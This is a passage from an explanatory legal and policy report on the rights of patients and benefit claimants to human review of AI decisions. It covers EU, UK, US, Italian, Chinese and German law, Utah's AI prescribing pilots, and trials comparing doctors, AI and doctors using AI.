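| Start of the high-risk rules | | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence should prevail), and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

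None of this entitles the mother to human review of her own case. An agency could probably comply by having a trained official monitor a thousand cases at once, as long as the official could intervene when something looked wrong. The official might never open her file, and she could not demand it. She could complain to the authority that enforces the Act, but it might make the agency improve its oversight without anyone reconsidering her payment. The impact assessment under Article 27 also concerns the system as a whole. In it, the public body must describe its oversight arrangements and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

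Article 86 gives a person harmed by a decision the right to ask the deployer to explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case, this one is available even if an official made the final decision, which should help with the odd consequence described above. But the decision stands unless some other law allows the person to challenge it.

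The patient would not normally get even that, because Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III. Diagnostic devices are classed as high-risk by a different route, and most are not listed there, although software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is. The Commission's proposed revision of the device rules, published in December 2025, would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's annexes where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The requirements would then have to come through medical device law.

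Article 86 will probably also be of little use to claimants before December 2027. It is outside the chapter that the July changes postponed, but it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system. For high-risk systems that public authorities already use, the Act as adopted in 2024 set a compliance deadline of August 2030.

### Britain after the 2025 Act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to let a machine make a significant decision about someone. It can rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, as long as it provides safeguards.

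Data protection law would therefore allow HMRC to decide to suspend Child Benefit solely by automated means. HMRC would have to tell the mother about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In one respect she would be better placed than a claimant in Dublin. The British safeguards expressly cover significant, solely automated decisions that rest on legislation, so she would not need a court to infer a right to human intervention from a preamble.

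A stricter rule applies to health data and other sensitive information, such as ethnic origin and religion. A machine may make a significant decision that uses such data, even in part, if the person gives explicit consent. Without that consent, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

A hospital letter about sepsis is health data, unlike travel records. If the mother sent one in and software took it into account in deciding whether to restart her payment, the stricter rule would apply. That rule may not hinder government departments much, because they usually act under legislation and can often point to a public interest. A private company will find it harder to satisfy. The Scottish patient's photographs are health data from the start, so it matters a good deal whether "no disease" counts as a significant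 decision.

Under the new British test, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. When assessing this, an organisation has to consider, among other things, how far the result came from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, which could give benefits offices clear standards or let a minister declare that a quick approval is enough.

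It is also unclear what counts as "human intervention" after an automated decision, since it may not require anyone to decide the case again. An official who checked that the mother's name matched the travel record might claim to have intervened, but the mother would have good grounds to argue that this defeats her separate right to contest the decision.

### The United States

Federal law in the United States contains no general right like the one in Article 22, so people rely on the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, the rules of particular programmes and state law. California's privacy regulator, for example, has adopted rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and health care. Businesses must comply from January 2027, but the rules do not bind government agencies.

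The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022, was the closest thing to a national statement of the right. One of its five principles was that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human, where appropriate, and to reach someone who can fix problems. The Blueprint was never binding, but in March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget turned part of it into instructions for federal agencies, including one to offer an opt-out where practicable. The Trump administration replaced those instructions in April 2025.

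The replacement, memorandum M-25-21, concerns "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes medical diagnosis and decisions on eligibility for government benefits. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices. They must test a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who operate it and arrange suitable human oversight. People affected by its decisions must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", but they no longer have a general opt-out. An agency that cannot comply has to stop using the system, though its chief AI officer may waive particular requirements in writing.

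If the Department of Veterans Affairs used such a system to refuse a veteran's disability claim, the memorandum should let her have a person review the refusal. But the memorandum is an instruction from one part of the executive branch to another, so if the department ignored it, she would normally have to sue under some other law. The memorandum also does not bind the state agencies that decide who qualifies for food assistance and for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

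## Who may lawfully make a diagnosis

The general rules on automated decisions protect the patient with diabetes only weakly, because a finding of "no disease" may not count as a significant decision about her. Medical law may protect her better. Governments wrote its two parts for different purposes. Licensing law determines who may practise medicine, and device law determines what a company may sell and for what use. A regulator can therefore let a company sell software that reads her photographs by itself, even where licensing law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis.

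### Licences and device authorisations

A medical licence lets a doctor diagnose almost any condition, and a licensing board can discipline her if her care falls below that of a reasonably careful colleague. In California, only a licensed "natural person" may practise medicine, and AI may not diagnose or treat anyone, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a bill on medical AI. A doctor there may still use AI as a tool. She need not meet the patient or speak with the patient in real time if the standard of care allows it.

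A device authorisation covers only one product for a stated use, such as finding a particular disease in adults with a particular camera. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises devices, while each state licenses its own doctors. In the European Union, an independent body checks most diagnostic software before the maker can put a CE mark on it and sell it in every member state. But the EU's Medical Device Regulation leaves countries free to decide which professionals may use a device, so a hospital using a CE-marked device must still follow any national rule that requires a doctor.

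Britain reserves fewer activities for doctors than most countries do. The Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to pretend to be a registered doctor and reserves certain posts for registered doctors, but it does not reserve diagnosis itself. The Scottish health service therefore seems not to have needed an exemption from licensing law to let software clear patients.

### An eye test that no doctor reads

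In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, as the Scottish programme does. It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph both of the patient's eyes and submit the pictures. If the pictures are clear enough, the software reports either that the patient has "more than mild" retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that she does not and should come back in 12 months. If the staff cannot get a clear picture, she also goes to a specialist.

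Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) reported the trial that supported the authorisation in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They recruited 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the pictures had no experience photographing retinas and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, along with scans of the retina's layers, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images.

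Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease by the Wisconsin grading. The software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent, and cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5 per cent. The researchers had deliberately recruited some patients at higher risk. After they corrected for this, the figures were 87.2 and 90.7 per cent, above the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent they had set in advance.

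A patient with a result needs to know how often results like hers are wrong. The software cleared 581 people, of whom 25, or about one in 23, had the disease. It referred 238 people, of whom 65, more than a quarter, did not have it. In a group where the disease is less common, a negative result would be more trustworthy, but a larger share of referrals would be unnecessary.

The Wisconsin graders had better images than any doctor's surgery could produce, so they were a demanding standard. But the trial did not compare the software with the doctors who would otherwise have examined these patients' eyes, so it does not show which would have missed more disease. Michael Abràmoff also founded the company that makes IDx-DR, and the company paid for the trial. In the software's favour, many Americans with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, so for some patients the alternative is no examination.

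A specialist still handles everything beyond that one question. The software cannot choose a treatment, and it does not look for glaucoma or any other eye disease. The FDA also excluded pregnant patients, whose retinopathy can worsen quickly, and people who have had eye surgery or who report blurred vision or floaters. Someone therefore has to ask patients about these things before taking the photographs, even though the device is autonomous.

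IDx-DR fits within state licensing law because a doctor orders the test and remains responsible for the patient, as with a blood test. Since 2021 American doctors have had a billing code for retinal imaging with "autonomous analysis and report", and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays for it. Under this arrangement the software's answer counts as a test result, not a diagnosis, although the FDA calls this type of product a "retinal diagnostic software device". A state board that took that name literally could object that the software was practising medicine without a licence.

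### Autonomous devices since 2018

The FDA placed IDx-DR in a new category of moderate-risk device. Later makers could win clearance by showing that their product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. European regulators have accepted autonomous software for eyes, chest X-rays and skin lesions.

| Product | Where and when | What it may conclude without a clinician |
|---|---|---|
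| EyeArt | United States, 2020 | Whether an adult with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy |
| AEYE-DS | United States, 2022, and with a handheld camera in 2024 | The same |
| ChestLink | European Union, 2022 | That a chest X-ray shows nothing abnormal |
| DERM | European Union, 2025 | That a skin lesion is benign |

These products mostly decide which patients do not need a specialist. ChestLink, for instance, issues a report by itself only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads the rest.

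ChestLink also shows that an authorised device can still need a doctor. An EU directive on radiation safety requires a practitioner to take clinical responsibility for every medical X-ray, including for evaluating the result. A hospital could argue that a radiologist who supervises the software meets this requirement without opening each image. A cautious hospital lawyer would probably want her to open them, and the software would then save much less of her time. Retinal photography uses ordinary light, so the directive does not affect it.

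### Laws that reserve the decision to a doctor

Italy has the plainest rule. Law 132 of 2025, in force since that October, allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but leaves the decision "always" to members of the medical profession. An Italian clinic could buy an autonomous eye-screening device with a CE mark, but a doctor would still have to decide whether the patient had the disease.

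Italy's law does not specify what a doctor must do to make the decision her own. She might study the photographs herself or quickly approve a hundred results. The text suggests that a human must decide, but a clinic could read it as requiring only a sign-off. The article on health care also contains no penalty of its own, so its meaning may depend on what courts expect of a doctor after something has gone wrong. The wording does little to prevent a problem Fasan (2025) warns of in *Regulating the use of artificial intelligence in the doctor-patient relationship?*, that a doctor who defers to software uncritically can hand over her authority without formally delegating it.

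China's rules are narrower and easier to check. The National Health Commission's 2022 trial rules on online care forbid AI software from impersonating or replacing the doctor. The platform must verify the doctor's identity before the consultation. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription personally, and AI may not generate prescriptions automatically. That seems to rule out even having software write every prescription for a doctor to approve. An inspector can compare login records with prescriptions, which is far simpler than finding out whether a doctor exercised judgement.

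The online rules do not cover a hospital's own scanning room. Under earlier rules from 2018, online doctors may see only returning patients with common or chronic conditions. Chinese device law has also been cautious. In 2020 the regulator approved two programs for reading diabetic patients' retinal photographs, both as aids to a doctor's diagnosis.

German law reaches a similar result without mentioning AI. Anyone practising as a doctor needs a state licence. A separate 1939 statute requires a permit for anyone else who practises *Heilkunde*, roughly the healing arts, which it defines to include diagnosing disease as an occupation. Practising without the required permit is a crime. Germany's public health insurers also generally pay for medical treatment only when a doctor provides it or someone else assists on a doctor's instructions.

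The German legislature had unqualified healers in mind, so it is hard to say how the statute applies to a program. Software cannot hold a permit or be imprisoned, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company selling the results, or the clinic passing them on, was itself practising *Heilkunde*. The statute does not give doctors a monopoly, since it also allows *Heilpraktiker*, licensed practitioners without a medical degree, to diagnose many conditions. If the patient moved to Munich, she could expect a doctor to take responsibility for her result, but mainly because of how the profession and the insurers work. Unlike Italian law, German law has no provision she could cite to demand this.

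### Utah's waivers

A 2024 Utah statute lets the state temporarily waive particular requirements, including licensing rules, so that selected companies can test AI under supervision (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). Utah used the statute in January 2026 for Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The chatbot asks patients about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send the renewal to the pharmacy or refer the patient to a doctor who works for the company.

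The pilot covers 30-, 60- and 90-day prescription renewals. The software may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months, and either party can end it at any time. Doctronic must tell patients at the start that they are dealing with AI, and report every month how often its doctors agree with the software. Patients keep all their usual legal remedies if the software harms them.

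The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of this agreement only after it was made. Eleven members asked the state to halt the pilot, arguing that a drug that was safe three months ago may since have caused side effects or may interact with a new drug. News From The States reports that the state refused, saying a doctor was still reviewing each renewal.

That answer was reasonable for the first of the pilot's three phases, in which a licensed practitioner had to approve every request. This kind of sign-off raises few problems under licensing law. But the answer does not address the board's worry about the later phases, when the software will act alone. ABC News (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, and that none of the five specialists overseeing the programme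 was a doctor.

The evidence from the first phase is thin. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents, and the company rated disagreements between its software and its doctors as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. Doctronic had earlier told regulators that its software's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. But urgent care is a different task from renewal, where the danger is that an occasional patient should stop taking a drug she has taken for years. Her own doctor's records might help identify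 such a case, and in May the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to make access to such records a condition of the pilot.

Utah has since gone further, approving software from Nolla Health in October that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors and prices from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Unlike a renewal, which relies on a diagnosis a doctor has already made, a first prescription needs a new one. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two more new pilots, one for refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Utah had one earlier agreement involving diagnosis,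 with Dentacor, whose software helps to diagnose certain dental conditions (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*).

Federal law also limits prescribing to licensed practitioners, and a state cannot waive it. Utah's pilots therefore depend on federal regulators not intervening, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission. If the FDA leaves the software to Utah as medical practice, and Utah waives its rules on medical practice, only the terms of the pilot protect the patient.

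### Bills to let AI prescribe

Some legislators would make the change permanent. In January 2025, the Arizona congressman David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

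Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to formally license AI medical services, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the AP that Utah was already "giving something that is not human a medical license". He does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

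An official licence might be safer than a waiver, because the legislature would have to set an entry test and say who could withdraw the licence. But licensing works on people partly because they fear losing their livelihood. Software has no such fear, so the penalty would have to fall on the company. A board that suspended the licence would also stop every copy of the software at once, which would protect patients quickly but could leave thousands of them without a prescriber on the same day.

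### California's compromise

California adopted a looser rule in 2026 than the strict one it first considered. In March the nurses' union behind the bill, AB 1979, said it would ban using AI for anything that needs a licensed professional's judgement, including diagnoses and patient assessments (summary published by National Nurses United). By late April the bill would have forbidden any clinical decision based solely on software and required a professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision that relied on it (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, May 2026).

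The July version replaced both requirements with a duty on hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement. Opponents of the bill had included hospitals, insurers, device makers and the state's radiologists. The California Hospital Association ended up neutral, according to its *Bill Tracker*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September.

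A doctor can retain the ability to disagree with software without using it. Under the April wording, a patient could have complained that nobody had exercised judgement in her case. Under the text that became law, a clinic can reply that her doctor was free to disagree. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) puts this part of the package under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". The heading is a fair description of the doctor's power, but the law places the duty on the clinic and does not oblige the doctor to make the call.

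A firmer provision of AB 1979 bars a clinic from using AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law requires a licensed person to perform, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The effect on a device like IDx-DR depends on whether reading a retinal photograph is a test or a diagnosis. If it is a test, a medical assistant may take the pictures and the software may read them, but if it is a diagnosis, the clinic is breaking the law by working this way. The statute does not resolve this, so a careful clinic would have a doctor order each test and look at the result before the patient receives it. The regulator that already oversees the doctor or facility handles violations, and a licensing board can ask a court for an injunction if the violation amounts to unlicensed practice.

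Newsom also signed SB 503, which requires developers and users of these systems to identify, document and reduce certain risks of bias. Users must also keep monitoring for them. The bill does not require human involvement in individual cases. It resembles Huq's preferred approach of testing the whole system.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed two bills that would have strengthened the human requirement. AB 2575 would have stopped employers from punishing a health worker solely for overriding clinical software or for relying on it, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. Under SB 903, software could have scored a patient's mental health questionnaire, but a licensed professional would have had to interpret the score. The bill would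 also have banned companies from advertising chatbots as psychotherapy, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session* (2026). Newsom thought its restrictions were too broad, particularly the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results.

The physician Azra Bihorac, writing in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), asks what happens when a clinician's judgement means resisting a system that her employer has bought and encourages everyone to use. Her question points to the main weakness of AB 1979. The governor's objection to AB 2575 has some force, because a labour official is badly placed to decide whether a radiologist was right to ignore a program. But the legislature could have had the medical board decide that. Without some protection of this kind, a doctor in a busy clinic may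 have the legal right to use her own judgement but find it hard to do so.

### The FDA and software that does a doctor's job

Device law works best with a product that answers one question, because a trial can count its right and wrong answers. A general medical chatbot can take a history, suggest a diagnosis, order tests and recommend treatment, which is closer to a doctor's work. A trial of 900 patients could not cover all of these tasks.

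In American law, the involvement of a professional can already affect whether the FDA regulates a piece of medical software. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, as long as the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. A company can therefore sometimes avoid device regulation by having its software advise a doctor instead of the patient. This gives the company a reason to involve a doctor, but not necessarily to make sure the doctor has much time to consider the recommendation.

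In 2026 the FDA sought comments on a proposal for regulating devices that use generative AI. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices able to perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion between regulators. These concerns may stem from the focus on "competency", because states assess competence when they license doctors, while the FDA has traditionally assessed whether a product is safe and effective for a stated use. If the FDA starts to assess programs as though they were trainee doctors, its work will resemble state licensing.

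Health care providers who commented on the proposal want the developer to answer for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because it is best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their position is in tension with laws that reserve the diagnosis to a doctor, since a profession that wants the final say will find it hard to leave all the responsibility to the developer.

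The FDA's authorisation would not settle whether a state must let the software practise medicine. California could keep its rule that only a natural person may diagnose, and Utah could keep waiving its own. A patient's right to a human doctor might then depend on which state she lived in, just as it already differs between England and Scotland.

### Telling the patient instead

A legislature that does not want to require a doctor could instead require someone to tell the patient about the software. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez 2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, begins with a patient who has had an MRI scan. A doctor she trusts signs a report that there is no tumour. Weeks later she discovers that an algorithm ruled out the cancer, a fact that nobody had a legal duty to tell her.

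Rodriguez bases the argument on *Canterbury v. Spence*, an American case under which a doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would consider important in deciding about her care. Courts already treat it as relevant to a patient's choice when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Rodriguez argues that the use of a machine's judgement is relevant in the same way. Under the proposed rule, doctors would have to disclose AI once it went beyond being a background tool and became a "meaningful participant" in diagnosis or treatment. The rule would not require a technical explanation, let the patient veto the AI or guarantee her a doctor working without it.

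The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen has argued, as Fasan notes, that American consent law does not require doctors to tell patients when they use AI. A doctor draws on her training, colleagues and journal articles without listing them for the patient, and on this view AI is one more influence. The comparison is persuasive for a program that sharpens an image or moves an urgent scan up the queue. It is weaker for IDx-DR, which, unlike a journal article, examines the patient and produces a result. If that result will stand unless a person intervenes, the patient has a good reason to want to know that it came from software.

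Since 2021, French law has required professionals who use a medical device based on machine learning to make sure that the patient knows about the device and any resulting interpretation. Italy's Law 132 gives patients a right to know that AI is in use. Texas requires practitioners to disclose their use of AI in diagnosis and to review the records the AI creates.

California's medical licensing law contains no general duty to tell patients about AI. According to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*, a 2024 statute, AB 3030, does require a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human when generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical information. Neither is required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Because the statute applies only to messages, a patient might not be told that software had read her scan.

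China's Civil Code requires doctors to explain a patient's condition and treatment, and to obtain explicit consent for surgery and for special examinations and treatments. Zhang (2026), in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, describes a patient whose eyelid drooped after competent surgery. The hospital was still liable because it had not warned the family of that specific risk. Zhang proposes sorting medical AI into four levels of autonomy and matching the duty to inform to each level. This seems more useful than a single notice for all software, which patients would soon learn to ignore. Zhang also expects some doctors to over-disclose to protect themselves, which would leave patients more anxious and no better able to choose.

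Disclosure costs far less than a second reader and does not slow down a screening programme. But it may deter patients, since a mention of AI put some people off seeking care in Chen and Cui's experiment. A notice that persuades a woman with diabetes to skip her eye test has harmed her. A notice is useful to her if it states that software has cleared her, that it looked for only one disease, and that she should ring a given number if her vision blurs. The number gives her human contact, which the notice alone does not. It could also give her review on request if the clinic had to let a grader look at her photographs when she asked.

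## Whether a doctor's review improves an AI diagnosis

Laws that allow only a doctor to make a diagnosis, such as Italy's, rest partly on the belief that the doctor will catch the software's mistakes. Many studies have compared doctors with diagnostic AI, but few have tested that belief.

Many studies compare the accuracy of doctors and AI on the same cases. Others give AI to only some of the doctors, to find out whether it helps them. To test a sign-off rule, researchers have to compare doctors using AI with AI alone, which shows what the doctor's approval adds. Suppose a doctor gets 70 cases in 100 right alone, the software gets 90, and the doctor gets 80 when she can see the software's answer. A hospital that relied on doctors would be right to buy the software, but if a law then required the doctor's approval, ten fewer patients in every hundred would be diagnosed correctly than if the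 software worked alone.

### Doctors against AI

In October 2026 *Science* published a study of Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which the company presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In the system, a language model plays a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The researchers tested it on 304 unusually puzzling cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency department cases.

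*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. The participant, either a doctor or the AI, starts with a short summary of the patient. A separate language model has the rest of the file and reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it. The participant decides when to stop and give a diagnosis, which another model compares with the published one.

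MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of the journal cases, compared with 36 per cent for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22 per cent for physicians without them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system scored 80 per cent on the emergency cases and physicians 47 per cent. A version that used tests sparingly still scored 81 per cent on the journal cases, so the system's advantage did not depend on ordering every available test.

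The system was plainly better than the doctors on this task, but the task leaves out much of medicine. A generalist seeing one of the journal's patients would normally call in a specialist, and Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not teams. A language model answered for the patient, so nobody had to notice that she was short of breath or coax her to describe her symptoms. The journal's cases all end in a diagnosis, so they cannot show how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person. A simulation also cannot show whether patients would receive better treatment or live longer.

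Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study would involve real patients, but it still would not test whether a doctor's review improves the AI's diagnosis.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used the records of real emergency patients. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess tested an OpenAI reasoning model, which in one case correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus explained the illness, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). Early in the emergency visit, when little information was available, the model reached a correct or very close diagnosis in about 67 per cent of cases, against 50 to 55 per cent for physicians,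 according to a *Science* news report quoted by Human Progress. The model worked only from text.

The model was o1, from 2024. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, advises treating such models as "adjuncts" until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive. This cautious advice assumes that a doctor using the model would do at least as well as the model alone.

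### Doctors using AI against AI alone

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested that assumption on 180 radiologists. The radiologists estimated how likely it was that chest X-rays showed various conditions. For some cases they could see the predictions of CheXpert, a model that Stanford researchers published in 2019, and for some they could see the patient's clinical history.

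CheXpert's predictions were more accurate than those of most of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the software was confident but reduced it when the software was unsure. Seeing the patient's clinical history did make radiologists more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the problem with the predictions to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the software too little weight compared with their own view, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence, although they and the software were examining the same image and could be misled by the same shadow. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually send a case to either a radiologist or the software, not both.

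Later trials used language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers had written a careful prompt for it, while the doctors had no training in using it, so some of the doctors' shortfall may come from poor prompts rather than from rejecting good answers.

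Goh's team tested 92 doctors on managing a patient's care instead of diagnosing the disease in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). This time GPT-4 did help the doctors, but they scored no higher than GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues changed how clinicians and the software worked together in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). The clinician and a version of GPT-4 each made a diagnosis, and the software then listed where they agreed and disagreed. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the software's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

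| Trial | Task | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Managing care | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnosis | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 90% |

The trials used different scoring methods, so the figures can be compared only within a row. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between AI alone and either group using AI, though a trial of 70 people could miss a real difference. Better design seems to have closed most of the gap that appeared in 2024. But a doctor's involvement did not raise the score above what the software achieved alone in any of the three trials. If the purpose of a sign-off rule is accuracy, the doctor's involvement would need to do that.

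*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found much the same in other fields. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One likely reason is that a reviewer has to know when her own judgement is better than the AI's, which is difficult on a task the AI does better.

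If this pattern holds, a doctor's review will add less accuracy as diagnostic AI improves. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for the doctor to find, and those that remain are probably harder to see. These trials may already overstate the benefit of a doctor's review, because they used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. On treatment cases from Goh's later trial, o1 scored about twice as high as the doctors who had used GPT-4.

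The written cases put doctors at one disadvantage, because they give the doctor and the software the same facts. In a clinic, the doctor may know something that is not in the record, such as that the patient has stopped taking her tablets. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did better with the clinical history, which CheXpert did not receive. A doctor at the bedside therefore has a better chance of improving an AI diagnosis than a grader who has only the retinal photographs that the software analyses.

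Some clinics use AI to check the clinician instead. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Some of its clinicians had a tool running on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found that the group with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not clearly differ between the groups. The study compared clinicians with and without AI, so it does not show how the software would have performed alone. But it involved real patients, and the clinician had to start thinking about the case before the software could comment.

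### Breast screening with fewer human readers

The strongest evidence from ordinary care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Sweden, like many European countries, normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the high-risk mammograms and one read the rest, according to Lund University.

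Radiologists carried out about 61,000 readings in the AI group and 110,000 in the other, a reduction of 44 per cent. They also found 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Those results came out first, and they did not show whether finding the additional cancers benefited the women, because some breast cancers grow too slowly ever to cause harm.

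The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, cancers that screening missed and that came to light before the next round or within two years of the last. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 in the other group (93 women). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher than the other group's. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met its target.

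ecancer reports this as a 12 per cent reduction in later breast cancer diagnoses. That is more than the trial established, because the interval runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. It is safer to conclude that halving most of the human reading did not make matters appreciably worse.

Other results favoured the AI group. Screening there found 80.5 per cent of the cancers eventually diagnosed, against 73.8 per cent with double reading, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. The share of cancers found can rise just because screening finds more slow-growing ones. More reassuringly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), or of a type that tends to be aggressive (43 against 59). These numbers are small, and Gommers and colleagues present them only as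 a description. The trial also took place in one country, so a programme with less experienced radiologists might get different results.

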